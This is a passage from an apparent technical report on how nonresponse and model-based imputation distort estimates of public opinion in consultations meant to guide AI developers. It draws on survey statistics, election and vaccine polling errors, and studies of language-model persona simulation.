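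People create the remaining gaps by skipping some questions (*item nonresponse*) or not taking part at all (*unit nonresponse*). According to Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, statisticians commonly impute answers for item nonresponse and reweight respondents for unit nonresponse. They also describe people with no chance of selection, such as those in households without internet when the survey is online. The designer creates that gap, and there is no rule for filling it from the recorded votes because nobody in that position has voted.

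A designer knows the rule the platform uses to choose which statements each person sees, and can account for the votes that are missing because of it. No such rule exists for a person who reads a statement, feels uncomfortable and closes the page. The vote matrix shows both kinds of missing vote as the same empty cell, so the designer can tell them apart only if the platform also logged what each person saw.

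Participants on Polis also decide when to stop. Anthropic's 2023 exercise averaged about 38 votes per person, which would be the average if two-thirds of people had cast 10 votes and the rest 95. In that case, a third of the participants would have supplied more than 80% of the votes. Polis counts votes, so people who stay longer have more influence on the vote shares, and those who leave before their seventh vote do not appear in any opinion group. If people who are bored or annoyed by the statements leave early, the later votes come disproportionately from people who like the exercise. Anyone with the public vote records could compare early leavers with everyone else on the statements both groups saw. A difference would rule out MCAR, but it would not show what the early leavers thought of the statements they never reached. Making people stay longer isn't a good solution because, as Lindeboom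 and colleagues point out, voters may report their views less accurately when they have too many questions to answer.

### A principle that half the public rejects

The damage from nonignorable silence is easiest to see in an example where everyone's opinion is known. Of 1,000 people, 500 approve of a principle and 500 disapprove. Of those who approve, 60% answer, compared with 20% of those who disapprove. Neither approval nor silence is related to any trait the developer has recorded.

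| | Answer | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Disapprove | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The developer sees 300 yeses and 100 noes, so 75% of the people who answered approve. A model trained on these answers has no data showing that silent people differ, so it predicts approval for 75% of them, or 450 of the 600. With the 300 real approvals, the completed table shows 750 approvals out of 1,000, or 75%. The true figure is 50%, because only a third of the silent people approve. A developer who accepted every principle with at least 70% support would adopt this one.

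A model that fills in each missing answer with the single most likely one does even worse. It marks all 600 silent people as approving and produces an estimate of 90% approval.

The developer could not detect the problem from the 400 answers, because they would look the same if 750 people approved and everyone was 40% likely to answer.

Adding predicted answers only makes the estimate look more precise. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $\hat{p}$ based on $n$ answers is $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. If the developer counts predictions as answers for everyone in a town of 10,000 where half the residents approve, the formula gives a margin of about 1 percentage point. For a city of 100,000 with the same split, it gives about 0.3 points.

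| Rows analysed | Rows with a real answer | Estimated approval | Stated margin | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 75% | ±4.2 points | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 75% | ±2.7 points | 25 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 75% | ±0.8 points | 25 points |
| 100,000 | 400 | 75% | ±0.3 points | 25 points |

The interval based on real answers alone, about 71% to 79%, already misses the truth. A more careful developer would use multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and widens the interval to reflect how much the results vary. That fixes the margin in the later rows, but the interval stays centred on 75%.

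In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) took 140 questions from American surveys and sampled 500 respondents for each. They deleted half the answers under different mechanisms, then used the filled-in data to estimate how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology. With a standard form of multiple imputation, 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time when answers were missing completely at random (MCAR), 95% when they were missing at random (MAR) and 88% when they were missing not at random (MNAR). That drop is fairly modest, but estimating this relationship is an easier test than estimating an approval share. Losing people because of their opinion shifts an approval share directly, but it can leave the slope of a line relating ideology to that opinion unchanged.

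### Evidence from surveys on race, votes and vaccines

The best evidence on how often people's silence depends on their opinions comes from cases where researchers could compare surveys with an outside record.

In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), the political scientist Adam Berinsky studied people who answered "don't know" when a 1992 survey asked Americans about government efforts to integrate schools. He modelled jointly who would give an opinion and what the opinion would be, and found that some opponents of integration were likely to say "don't know" rather than state their opposition. Polls therefore overstated support for integration. Because this kind of correction relies on assumptions about how silence and opinion are related, Berinsky also tried it on New York's 1989 mayoral election, in which the Democrat David Dinkins became the city's first Black mayor. The corrected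 figures were closer to the result than the raw pre-election polls were.

People may also use the "pass" button on Polis to hide disagreement. Polis counts a pass as a vote when it calculates the share of voters who agree with a statement, so passing lowers that share as much as disagreeing does. A program that treated passes as missing votes and predicted them from the other votes could count some of these opponents as supporters.

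In 2020, US election polls overstated support for Joe Biden and other Democrats. The Conversation's *Election polls in 2020 produced error of unusual magnitude* reports that the error in the presidential race was the largest in 40 years, and that polls underestimated support for Donald Trump whatever method the pollsters used. According to Pew Research Center, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) found no evidence that Trump supporters had concealed their choice from pollsters, so the suspected cause became the people who had never answered.

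COSSA's *AAPOR Releases Report Evaluating 2020 Election Polling* lists two kinds of nonresponse among the possible causes. Too few Republicans may have answered, or those who answered may have held different opinions from those who did not. A pollster who knows each respondent's party and the true number of Republicans can correct for a shortage of Republicans, because the gaps are MAR given party. If the Republicans who refuse to talk to pollsters are also the most loyal to Trump, the gaps are MNAR, and counting each Republican respondent more heavily gives more weight to people who are less loyal to Trump than those who refused. The task force suspected this second kind of nonresponse, but The Week's *2020 polls badly understated support for GOP candidates, review finds* quotes its conclusion that the available data could not establish the cause.

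Demographic profiles would have been little help. The broadcaster KVIA describes an adjustment to a 2020 poll that barely changed the figures for age, race, education and gender, which are among the traits developers most often put in a simulated person's profile. The adjustment did change the figures for party and past vote.

A poll's error in measuring the vote carries over only partly to its estimates of opinion on other subjects. Suppose a poll contains 4 points too many Biden voters and 4 points too few Trump voters, and that 80% of Biden voters and 30% of Trump voters support some rule for chatbots. The poll then overstates support for the rule by $0.04 \times 50 = 2$ points. If both camps support the rule at the same rate, the error is zero. This calculation assumes that the respondents in each camp are typical of that camp, but they may not be if other people declined to answer because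 of the survey's subject.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine. Delphi–Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave, and Axios–Ipsos had about 1,000, from a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses. By mid-May 2021, Delphi–Facebook's estimate was too high by 17 points, Household Pulse's by 14 and Axios–Ipsos's by 4. The 95% intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the official figure.

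Adjusting for more traits could in principle have removed some of the error. Delphi–Facebook did not adjust for education or race, and its sample had too many graduates and white people. Household Pulse adjusted for both and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May. Neither survey adjusted for political party, so part of the remaining error may come from responses that are missing at random (MAR) given party. Or people who take the trouble to answer a government survey may also be more willing to get vaccinated.

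*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys in India, with samples of about 25,000 and 2,700, and the larger one was also less accurate. The direction of the error is harder to predict. Of 34 German surveys in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 24 significantly overestimated vaccination and five significantly underestimated it, and most of the earliest estimates were too low.

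### How a tiny correlation ruins a large survey

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a formula that explains how 250,000 answers can be worse than 1,000. Let $N$ be the size of the population, $n$ the number of people who answer, $\bar{Y}_N$ the true share and $\bar{Y}_n$ the share among those who answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y$$

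Here $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$, which peaks at 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. The square root depends on what fraction of the population answered. The remaining term, $\rho_{R,Y}$, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between answering and agreeing across the whole population.

The proof starts from the share of agreement among people who answer, which equals the population average of $R \times Y$ divided by the average of $R$, $f = n/N$. Subtracting $\bar{Y}_N$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing that by $f$ gives the square root in the formula. The result is exact for any sample, random or not, provided people answer truthfully.

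In the 1,000-person example, the square root is $\sqrt{600/400} = 1.22$, $\sigma_Y$ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.41. Their product is 0.25, which is the 25-point error.

For Delphi–Facebook, with about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so the 17-point error implies a correlation of only about 0.011. The same formula gives Axios–Ipsos a correlation some sixty times smaller. The correlation reflects every source of error, including misreported vaccination, so it does not measure nonignorable silence alone. A simple random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which equals 17 points when $m$ is about 9. Bradley and colleagues, who also account for the survey's weights, likewise put Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size below 10 in April 2021.

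Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and voting for Trump. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's vote share about as accurately as a random sample of 400. The standard formula would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point for the 2.3 million answers, but the typical error would be about 2.5 points.

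These correlations can look negligible simply because few people took part. If the 1,000 people from the example belonged to a population of 100,000, half of whom approve, and nobody else were invited, the 400 answers would be the same and the error would still be 25 points. But the correlation would fall from 0.41 to 0.03, because almost everyone would be silent, whether they approve or not. Judging a correlation therefore requires knowing the sampling fraction.

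Matching respondents to the public on known traits does not necessarily remove non-response bias. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a 2024 survey of 60,000 people selected to resemble American adults on traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the survey underestimated Trump's share of the vote in every state. In California, its 4,035 respondents gave about as accurate an estimate as a random sample of 13 would. Some respondents did not vote, but restricting the analysis to confirmed voters reduced the typical state error only from 13 points to 12. The survey's final weights removed most of the bias, but they used the election result itself.

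A consultation on AI has no election result to check its findings against. Bradley and colleagues had the same problem when they moved from studying vaccinations to studying attitudes. In late March 2021, Delphi–Facebook's estimates of the share of people willing to be vaccinated were 8.5 percentage points lower, on average across the states, than Household Pulse's. Both surveys were very large, and there was no official count of willingness to compare them with.

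## How accurately models infer opinions

Developers usually test a model that infers opinions by withholding known answers and counting how many it predicts correctly. This measures accuracy on individuals, but most alignment targets depend on something else, such as the share of the public that approves of a principle. A model can score best on individuals and still estimate that share poorly.

### Why the best guesses make a misleading table

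In the earlier example of a public split evenly by age, 80% of people under 40 and 40% of older people support a statement. A model that has these exact rates but no other information about anyone would get the most answers right by marking every younger person as a supporter and every older person as an opponent. It could instead draw each person's answer at random, using the support rate for their age group as the odds, so that about 80% of the younger people and 40% of the older people come out as supporters.

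| How the model fills the table | Individual answers right | Overall support | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer for each person | 70% | 50% | 100 points |
| Random draw with the right odds | 60% | 60% | 40 points |
| The real public | | 60% | 40 points |

A developer who picks the rule with more correct answers gets a table that understates support by ten points and shows the age gap at two and a half times its true size.

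Prediction therefore aims to match a person's answer, while imputation aims to let anyone who analyses the completed table reach roughly the conclusions they would have reached with the real answers, and know how uncertain those conclusions are. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that judging imputations by accuracy favours methods that understate uncertainty.

Best guesses fail because they remove the disagreement among people who look alike to the model. The variance of $Y$, which measures how much answers differ, has two components:

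$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid X]\bigr) + E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X])$ is the variance between people with different traits, and $E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)]$ is the variance among people with the same traits. In the example the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from age and 0.20 from disagreement within each age group. A model that enters 0.8 for every younger person and 0.4 for every older one gets overall support right but keeps only a sixth of the variance. Drawing each person's answer at random with those probabilities restores the rest. A large table of drawn answers has the right totals, although each answer is a poor guide to what that person thinks.

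### Filling gaps in surveys

Holtdirk and colleagues ran the first experiment to test how well language models fill in missing survey answers. They deleted half the answers to each question in five settings. In one, answers were missing completely at random (MCAR). Two settings used data missing at random (MAR), and two used data missing not at random (MNAR). In each pair, people with high values were more likely to lose their answers in one setting, and people with low values in the other. Across four American and German surveys, the methods filled in more than five million answers.

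The aim was to recover the link between an opinion and political ideology, expressed as the slope of a line in standard deviations. The table gives the typical error in that slope and the *coverage*, which is how often a 95% confidence interval contains the true slope. The language model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Method | MCAR: error, coverage | MAR: error, coverage | MNAR: error, coverage |
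|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping people with a missing answer | 0.040, 96% | 0.046, 91% | 0.062, 89% |
| Standard multiple imputation | 0.038, 96% | 0.047, 95% | 0.052, 88% |
| Language model with the person's profile | 0.045, 76% | 0.064, 65% | 0.049, 78% |
| Language model with the profile and 100 similar respondents | 0.035, 91% | 0.044, 88% | 0.048, 88% |

When the prompt contained only a person's profile, as in most persona simulations, the language model's intervals missed the true value between 22% and 35% of the time. A stronger version added the answers of 100 similar people to the prompt. The model gave a probability for each possible answer, and the program sampled from those probabilities. This version's errors matched those of standard multiple imputation, but its intervals were narrower and missed the true value more often when answers were missing completely at random (MCAR) or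 missing at random (MAR).

The language model took about 15 minutes per run on specialised chips, compared with a few seconds for the statistical methods on an ordinary machine. The model's coverage also varied more by topic, falling as low as 76%, with the lowest figures on surveys about race and about gender and leadership. Standard imputation never fell below 86%. Holtdirk and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so stronger closed models might do better.

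The results under MNAR are mild because missing answers can shift an approval share without changing a slope. In this design, whether an MNAR answer goes missing depends only on the opinion, which is also the variable that the line uses to predict ideology (the regressor). People who hold a given opinion therefore have the same mix of ideologies whether or not their answers are missing. If the relationship is a straight line, the slope among the remaining people is correct on average, even if most opponents' answers are missing. This protection was incomplete, because Holtdirk and colleagues chose questions where deleting answers this way did change the slope.

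Ordinary prediction scores were a poor way to find the better imputers. Holtdirk and colleagues tried 84 ways of prompting one language model, then ranked them by accuracy and by how well they recovered the slope. The rank correlation between the two was at most 0.32, though random noise would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.6 to 0.7. When answers were missing not at random (MNAR), the correlation was near zero or negative.

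They also scored ten imputation methods on how closely the filled-in answers matched the real distribution of answers. Under MAR, these scores ranked the methods much as slope error did (a correlation of 0.90). Under MNAR, the two rankings were nearly unrelated (0.08), because every method that learned from the observed answers reproduced their skew. The language model given only profiles, not observed answers, came closest to the real distribution, although its intervals for the slope had some of the worst coverage. For a yes-or-no question, matching the distribution is the same as getting the approval share right, so a developer who wanted approval shares could have picked a different method from a researcher who wanted slopes.

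### Votes on consultation platforms

Data from consultation platforms have far more gaps than these surveys. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for predicting missing votes on 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and Make.org. The largest had 54,421 participants and 22 languages. The methods include copying the votes of people with similar voting histories, STUMP (the model behind Remesh), and a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements.

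For each statement, Lequeu and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for approval from the votes cast, then checked whether the approval share in the completed table fell inside it. If 80 of 100 voters agreed, for example, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. When votes are a random sample, the true shares fall inside such intervals for about 95% of statements. No method's completed table reached that rate on any consultation.

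Differences in accuracy on individual votes accounted for only 5% of the variation in how many statements passed. The neural network was the most accurate method but ranked fifth at keeping approval shares plausible. STUMP was slightly less accurate but distorted the results much less.

The methods probably produce implausible approval rates partly because they fill in each missing vote with "agree" or "disagree", whichever is more likely. A statement that 80% of people support can therefore easily come out at 95%. A shortage of votes does not seem to be the main problem. When Lequeu and colleagues gave the methods more of each person's votes, accuracy improved, but the share of statements with plausible approval rates stayed about the same.

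The intervals in this test come from the votes people cast, so a model could pass and still be wrong. If opponents of a statement tend to skip it, the interval is centred too high. A model that correctly predicted more opposition among the people who skipped it could then fail, while a model that reproduced the bias in the votes would pass.

For each statement, Lequeu and colleagues also measured the error for the demographic group whose approval the model predicted least accurately. This error averaged almost 22 points even for the best method. Some of that is probably noise, because in two of the three consultations with demographic data, people cast only about six votes per statement, and the test used 15% of them.

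Filling the gaps also rearranged the groups of like-minded voters. The best method averaged 23 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 100 means the same groups as before. A change that large could have altered the list of principles in Anthropic's 2023 exercise.

Errors in different groups can also cancel out, so the average looks right. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, found this in a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton. They deleted test-set answers, mostly from low-income and minority respondents, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill them in, using five respondents' complete answers as examples. The deleted answers were missing at random (MAR) because the model was given everyone's income and race.

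On questions about preparing for the hurricane, answered on a five-point scale, the model's average error was zero to three decimal places. But its answers were 0.41 points too low for vulnerable respondents (those with at least two of four characteristics: low income, minority race, renting and a health problem) and 0.34 points too high for everyone else. These errors cancelled out, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed them.

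In a harder setting, Wang and colleagues deleted all of vulnerable respondents' answers about hurricanes. They class these answers as missing not at random, but vulnerability is a recorded trait, so this is closer to an extreme case of missing at random. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had made the smallest typical errors in three milder settings, but here its predictions averaged 0.63 points too low.

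The language-model method that Wang and colleagues propose had a smaller bias, although their tables give conflicting values of −0.12 and +0.30. The method also had the help of a prompt describing how vulnerable people in a separate, complete sample had differed from everyone else, information that a developer may not have.

### Simulating a public from profiles

Research on simulating whole populations grew quickly after a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who gave the language model GPT-3 the profiles of American survey respondents. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3's answers reproduced the overall pattern of the real ones, but that Argyle and colleagues did not check whether they matched individuals' answers. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied much less than real ones. According to Wang and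 colleagues, they also found that the simulation exaggerated hostility between parties and between races roughly sevenfold. These studies used early models, and later ones write far more convincing answers.

Later models have not solved the problem, however. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports a test in which six language models, most of them from 2026, answered eight policy questions as 640 Korean personas. Each question offered two positions. The average difference from national surveys was between 23 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Four of the questions show how erratic the answers were:

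| Position | Share of Koreans who chose it | Share of personas, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth | 68% | 69–100% |
| Solve environmental problems with penalties rather than voluntary effort | 54% | 1–43% |
| Support families through tax benefits rather than cash | 56% | 2–11% |
| Relax income limits on housing loans rather than expand housing priority for families | 53% | 16–100% |

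Koreans were fairly evenly divided on most of the eight questions, so guessing 50% every time would have been wrong by an average of 9 points. Every model did much worse because its personas tended to agree with each other.

Giving the model basic demographics made its inferences more accurate, but a full life story brought no further improvement. The average error for GPT-6-sol, the main model, was 41 points with no profile, 30 with age, sex, education and region, and 31 with a full life story. Giving the personas the original survey questions, which had more than two options, did not help either.

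The personas also lacked variety within groups. On questions that asked for a first and second choice, two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4 to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46 to 47% of the time.

A simulation that gets the level of support wrong could still be useful if it showed which groups are more supportive. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6-sol got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. No model got more than 51 right. Many of the differences in the survey were small enough that their direction could be due to chance, but among the 39 differences larger than five points, GPT-6-sol got only 14 right and 19 wrong. All six models ran with reasoning switched off, so the test may understate what they can do.

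Models do better when a profile includes political views and the question is political. In the same researchers' test against South Korea's 2017 nuclear poll, the agents' profiles included each person's party. When support in the real poll differed by more than five points between two groups, the models usually identified the more supportive one. They were still poor at estimating how much support each group gave, with average errors of 10 to 32 points. In the real panel, 57% of those who took a side wanted reactor construction to resume, while the models' estimates ranged from 29% to 89%.

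American presidential votes are even easier to predict. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two language models predict how respondents to the American National Election Studies had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The profiles gave race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models got about 85% of individual votes right, and their estimates of the overall Democratic share were 1 to 3 points off. But a model may already have read a great deal about a past election between two well-known candidates, and there is no such record for a proposed chatbot rule.

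### Knowing more about each person

The shortage of variety might disappear if a model had more information about each person than a profile contains. Ku and colleagues tested this with a survey of Taiwanese voters taken after the 2024 election. They gave language models a respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then had them predict the same person's answers to 14 others. Always choosing the most common answer was right 47% of the time. The best language model was right 52% of the time, and a random forest trained on other respondents was right 58% of the time.

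The standard deviation of the language model's answers was 84% as large as the real one, compared with 72% for the random forest. The random forest was more accurate but lost more of the variation, as happens when a method fills in missing answers with best guesses. However, Ku and colleagues' prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each target question, which is what a developer would be trying to find out for a new principle.

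Accuracy also depended on the topic. The language models averaged 67% when predicting which party a person thought was best at improving welfare, an opinion that closely follows party loyalty. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, measured on an 11-point scale, they averaged 23%, while the random forest reached 56%. A simulation that predicts this question poorly misses the main division in Taiwanese politics.

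Park and colleagues report the most encouraging result for digital twins. They built agents of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews, and the agents scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey. The score is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which the same people repeated their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers when they retake a survey, an agent that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. This is a reasonable way to allow for people's inconsistency, but the agents matched fewer than 85% of the answers.

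*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) questions this result because the interviews are not public and it is unclear how much they overlapped with the test questions. Peng and colleagues therefore built digital twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

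Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between a person's answers and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin chose 6, the score for that question was 0.83.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own default answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
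| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers barely improved accuracy, but they did help the twins put people in the right order, which the correlation measures. Peng and colleagues explain how the order can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is wrong by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but their answers are now in the right order.

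Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20 is far lower than the one Park and colleagues reported, but the two measure different things. Park and colleagues compared answers across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for each question. If almost everyone rates clean water highly and parking fines poorly, a model that gives every person the same two ratings would have a high correlation across questions, even though its ratings don't reflect any differences between people. A developer who wants to know who disagrees with a principle needs the correlation across people.

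The twins were also unreliable about the public as a whole. Their average answer differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking only about ten people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, a difference that size would be nearly 18 percentage points. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

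Some errors were consistently in one direction. The twins' answers were more favorable to algorithmic hiring than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A similar bias in a consultation about AI would overstate support for permissive rules. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall.

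### Groups that differ too much or too little

Models can exaggerate the differences between groups by giving too much weight to a demographic label. When Qi and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 only a voter's gender, it named one candidate all 20 times for men and a different one all 20 times for women. Filling in the best guess every time turns a small difference in odds into a complete split.

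With the full profile, the exaggeration was smaller but still large. For 2020, the model put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. This made the gap between them about 20 points, 3.6 times the real gap of about 5. The errors partly cancelled out, so the overall share was only 3 points off.

Repeating the simulation did not fix this, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Qi and colleagues also instructed Claude not to under-represent the preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community, but this did not help either. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Native American voters went from 12 percentage points too high to 26, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 89 of these voters.

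Removing gender from the profile cut the largest error for a gender group by 42%, with no significant loss of accuracy. But removing race took Claude's estimate of Black voters' Democratic share from within one point of the true figure to 18.5 points below it. The other traits could not explain how differently Black and white voters had voted, so without race, the estimate for Black voters moved closer to the estimates for everyone else.

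Labour economists studied this second problem long before language models existed. About 30% of workers in the US Current Population Survey had no usable earnings figure, so the Census Bureau copied one from a similar worker, without matching the two on union status. Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match bias in wage gap estimates due to earnings imputation*, showed that this made the pay gap between union members and other workers look too small, an effect they called match bias.

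Suppose that 15% of workers belong to a union and earn $24 an hour, while the rest earn $20. Let $a$ be the share of union members whose earnings figure comes from a non-member, and $b$ the share of non-members whose figure comes from a member. The measured averages are then

$$\text{members: } 24(1-a) + 20a \qquad \text{non-members: } 20(1-b) + 24b$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-a-b) \times \text{true gap}$$

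If 30% of workers in both groups have copied earnings and the donors are a random mix, then $a = 0.30 \times 0.85 = 0.255$ and $b = 0.30 \times 0.15 = 0.045$. Their sum is 0.30, so the measured gap is 70% of the true one, or $2.80 instead of $4. The size of the union does not affect this result, because $a+b$ always equals the share of workers with copied earnings.

Copied earnings had a substantial effect on research into union pay. According to *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (2003), most labour economists put the union pay premium at about 15%. If copied earnings had shrunk that figure by 30%, the true premium would be about 21%. Hirsch and Schumacher likewise found that estimates for recent years were about 5 percentage points too low.

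The same formula applies to opinions. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another support a principle, a gap of 60 points. If a model fills in 30% of the answers without knowing who belongs to which group, or anything related to it, the gap in the completed table is 42 points. If only 3.4% of the votes were real, as in the 2023 Anthropic exercise, filling in the rest the same way would leave a gap of 2 points, and the principle would look almost equally popular with both groups.

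Some systems, such as Remesh but not Polis, count predicted votes. In these systems, how much of the gap between groups remains in the predictions depends on how much a person's other answers indicate about their group. If those answers fully identify the group, the model can preserve the gap even without a group label.

Recording a trait too coarsely also distorts the results. Bollinger and Hirsch (2005), in *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey*, found that matching workers by broad education or age groups flattened the earnings differences within each group and created large jumps between groups. A model that uses only the age range "45 to 64" would tend to give a 46-year-old and a 63-year-old the same chance of supporting a principle, with an abrupt change at 65.

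Match bias can also mislead researchers who did not fill in the missing data themselves. Hersch and Shinall (2018), in *Imputation Match Bias in Immigrant Wage Convergence*, found that researchers may have underestimated how quickly immigrants' earnings catch up with those of other Americans, because the Census Bureau had ignored immigrant status when it filled in missing earnings. A completed vote matrix carries the same risk. If the model that filled it in had no information about disability, someone who later uses the matrix to check whether disabled people wanted different rules for chatbots may find little difference even if the real one is large.

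## When bias from silence can be detected

Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with real answers. People who stayed silent gave no answers, so a developer who suspects that their silence depended on their opinions needs other evidence.

### Why the answers alone cannot settle it

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 300 approved of a principle, 100 disapproved and 600 stayed silent. Let $p$ be the true approval share, $a$ the response rate among people who approve, and $b$ the response rate among people who disapprove. The answers give the developer two equations:

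$$p\,a = 0.3 \qquad (1-p)\,b = 0.1$$

There are three unknowns, so very different publics fit the data exactly. Every row of this table produces 300 yeses, 100 noes and 600 silent people:

| People who approve | Share of them who answer | Share of the others who answer |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 14% |
| 500 | 60% | 20% |
| 750 | 40% | 40% |
| 900 | 33% | 100% |

Silence is unrelated to opinion only if 750 people approve. A larger survey would measure the 0.3 and the 0.1 more precisely, but we would still have two equations and three unknowns.

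Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this problem is general. Take any model in which silence depends on the missing answers (MNAR). There is always another model in which it does not (MAR), and the two fit the observed data equally well. The proof splits the model into two factors:

$$P(Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}, R) = P(Y_{\text{obs}}, R)\;P(Y_{\text{mis}} \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, R)$$

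The first factor covers everything the developer can see. The second covers what the missing answers would have been, and it doesn't affect the fit because its probabilities add up to 1 whatever they are. An analyst can therefore keep the first factor and replace the second with one that doesn't depend on who stayed silent. In the example, a third of the silent people approve under the MNAR model, while 75% approve under its MAR counterpart, the same rate as among the people who answered.

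The same steps work within any group of people who share the same traits. Knowing more traits can make MAR more believable, but a developer still can't confirm it from the answers. A developer can also fit a model that allows for MNAR and get a statistically significant result. As Molenberghs and colleagues point out, that result holds only if the model's assumed form is right, which the developer can't fully check from the data.

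Their example is a survey taken a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Staying at home counted as a no, so the aim was to estimate the share of people who both favoured independence and would turn out. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents left at least one of the questions about independence and turnout unanswered. Four MNAR models fitted the data perfectly and gave estimates of 74%, 76%, 82% and 87%. All four have the same MAR counterpart, which fitted just as well and gave 89%, close to the actual result of 88.5%. MAR was a good assumption in this case, but only the vote showed this.

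### What held-out votes can test

Developers test a model on votes they withhold from it (held-out votes). Somebody chose to cast each of these votes, so high accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the model predicts the preferences of people who chose not to vote.

Suppose the developer in the example trains a model on 320 of the 400 answers and holds out the other 80 at random. About 60 of those 80 will be approvals, so a model that predicts 75% approval will look well calibrated. Always guessing "approve" would be right for 75% of the held-out answers but only 33% of the people who stayed silent.

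The benchmark by Lequeu and colleagues has this limitation. They split each consultation's votes at random, using 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. This is a fair way to compare methods, but any bias in the training votes is also in the test votes. In their largest consultation, the 892,273 votes fill about 0.4% of the table, and the test covers none of the rest. They also discard neutral votes, so when someone passes to avoid stating an objection, that pass is missing from both the training and test data.

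A random split is a good test of gaps that the platform made at random. A developer could make the test harder by holding out all the votes of people who joined late or left early, but this still wouldn't test predictions about people who never voted.

Researchers who study recommender systems, which predict the songs or films a person will like, met the same problem years ago, because people mostly rate things they have picked themselves. In a study by Marlin and colleagues, *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), users of Yahoo!'s online radio service rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. These ratings differed markedly from ratings of songs that users had selected. Many users also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Marlin explained in a later talk, *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing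 Data* (2009), that ordinary tests had not revealed this bias because the biases in the training and test ratings cancel out. Methods that modelled why ratings were missing did significantly better on the randomly drawn songs.

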